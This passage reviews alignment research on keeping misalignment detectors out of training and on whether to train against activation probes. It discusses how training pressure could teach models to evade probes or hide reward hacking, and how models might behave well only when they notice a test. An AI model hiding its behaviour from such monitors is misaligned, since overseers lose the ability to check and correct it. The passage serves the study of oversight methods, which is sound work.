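Cost is a practical obstacle. A developer may want to choose among hundreds of answers in use, but cannot afford to sample that many for every training prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, estimate the result of a large search from a small group of answers. They assume that the highest scores follow the upper tail of a normal distribution, which gives

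expected best-of-n score ≈ μ + c × σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the top quarter, and c depends on n. Their method, TEA, gives extra weight to answers that raise this estimate.

With Llama 3.2 1B and 64 training samples per prompt, TEA reached an average best-of-128 score of 13.7, compared with 12.1 for GRPO and 12.0 for the 2024 method. However, this comparison used a single reward model for training, selection and grading, so it could not test the main advantage of the 2024 method, which is that true rewards can correct for the selector's mistakes.

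The shared reward model also makes TEA's own score less convincing. As a separate check, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-v4 Pro compare the selected answers. It picked TEA's answer over GRPO's on 152 of 250 prompts, which supports a real but moderate improvement. Against a version of GRPO that normalises its advantages, TEA won on 136 of 250, which could be due to chance.

### Keeping a scorer out of training

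A developer can also keep a scorer out of training and use it to test the finished model. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) explains why the developer can learn more from the scorer this way. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intended. The scorer passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model could pass after a small change to its weights.

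Out of 100 models trained without the test, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalises failure during training, nearly all the models may learn to pass, and the chance stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but MacDermott considers the 10% likely but not certain, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change training.

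A developer who tests models without training on the result has to train between five and six on average to get one that passes, because only 18 of the 100 models do. The benefit depends on good methods and a good test. If 1% of methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that the methods probably succeed or fail together. If alignment is so hard that almost none work, trying more won't help.

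The test can also become less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who uses the results to choose the next method is already optimising for the test, though much less strongly than by training on it. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects a strict division between measures for training and measures for testing. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, and the reply argues that some measures are more useful in training and others when held back for testing.

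#### The dispute over model internals

Researchers disagree most about training on tools that read a model's activations. Some call this "the most forbidden technique", and critics objected when Goodfire invested in it. The critics want to keep these tools for checking, for example, whether a model that behaves well is also honest. If training on a probe makes the activations look good without fixing the model, developers lose that check.

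In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda (February 2026) replies that all training optimises some proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on a model's behaviour, which can also look good for bad reasons. He sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on activations, and thinks whether to do it depends on experiments researchers have not yet done.

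Activations might also make some goals easier to specify. A developer may want a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not just because it has noticed that it is being tested. Two models could give identical answers for different reasons, and a reward based only on the text could not distinguish them.

Nanda also questions how much developers would lose. He does not yet trust any lie detector for language models, and he describes Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments as experimental. He does not expect every model to evade a probe, and even an imperfect probe may be enough if training can produce the desired behaviour more easily than it can hide the unwanted one.

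One commenter on the post objected that the order of the checks matters. After training on behaviour, a developer can still inspect the model's written reasoning and then its activations, but after training on activations there may be nothing left to inspect. Nanda answered that "model internals" covers many tools, so if a linear probe stops working, a non-linear probe or a probe for another concept may still work. That answer depends on the tools having different blind spots, the same condition scorer B had to meet.

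The same commenter worried that AI companies might adopt any technique that seems to stop reward hacking unless someone first shows that it only hides the problem. Nanda replied that other researchers could easily run that experiment, but proof of hidden behaviour might not be enough, since critics would also have to show that the damaged tools were useful.

Nanda expected engineering difficulties to keep companies from doing this in the near future, while a commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Another comment pointed out that developers have trained on reward models, which are much like probes, without obvious harm to interpretability. This is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary reward model computes its score from its own activations, which training the policy cannot change. It is therefore closer to Goodfire's frozen copy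 than to a probe on the policy itself.

#### Frozen and regularly retrained probes

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain during a run, for example every 100 updates. If training shifts the activations away from a frozen probe, a new probe can probably still find the information afterwards. With regular retraining, each new probe finds the information and the next updates train against that probe. The only lasting way to evade such probes is to represent the information in a form that no probe of that kind can read. He concedes that retraining would probably also suppress the unwanted behaviour better.

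A commenter questioned this reasoning, arguing that if a new probe could still read the activations after they shifted once, they might well be just as readable after the next shift, so continuing would be no riskier than starting. Nanda replied that the pressure accumulates over many rounds and will eventually make probing impossible.

Experiments published later in 2026 address parts of this dispute. The drift measured by Wong and colleagues (including Nanda) shows that a frozen probe can lose accuracy even when no gradients pass through it. Fel and colleagues could still detect cheating with a newly trained probe, which supports Nanda's view of frozen probes, at least for one small model on simple puzzles. But they trained the new probe after the model's training had ended, so its success doesn't show what would happen if developers retrained the probe throughout a long run.
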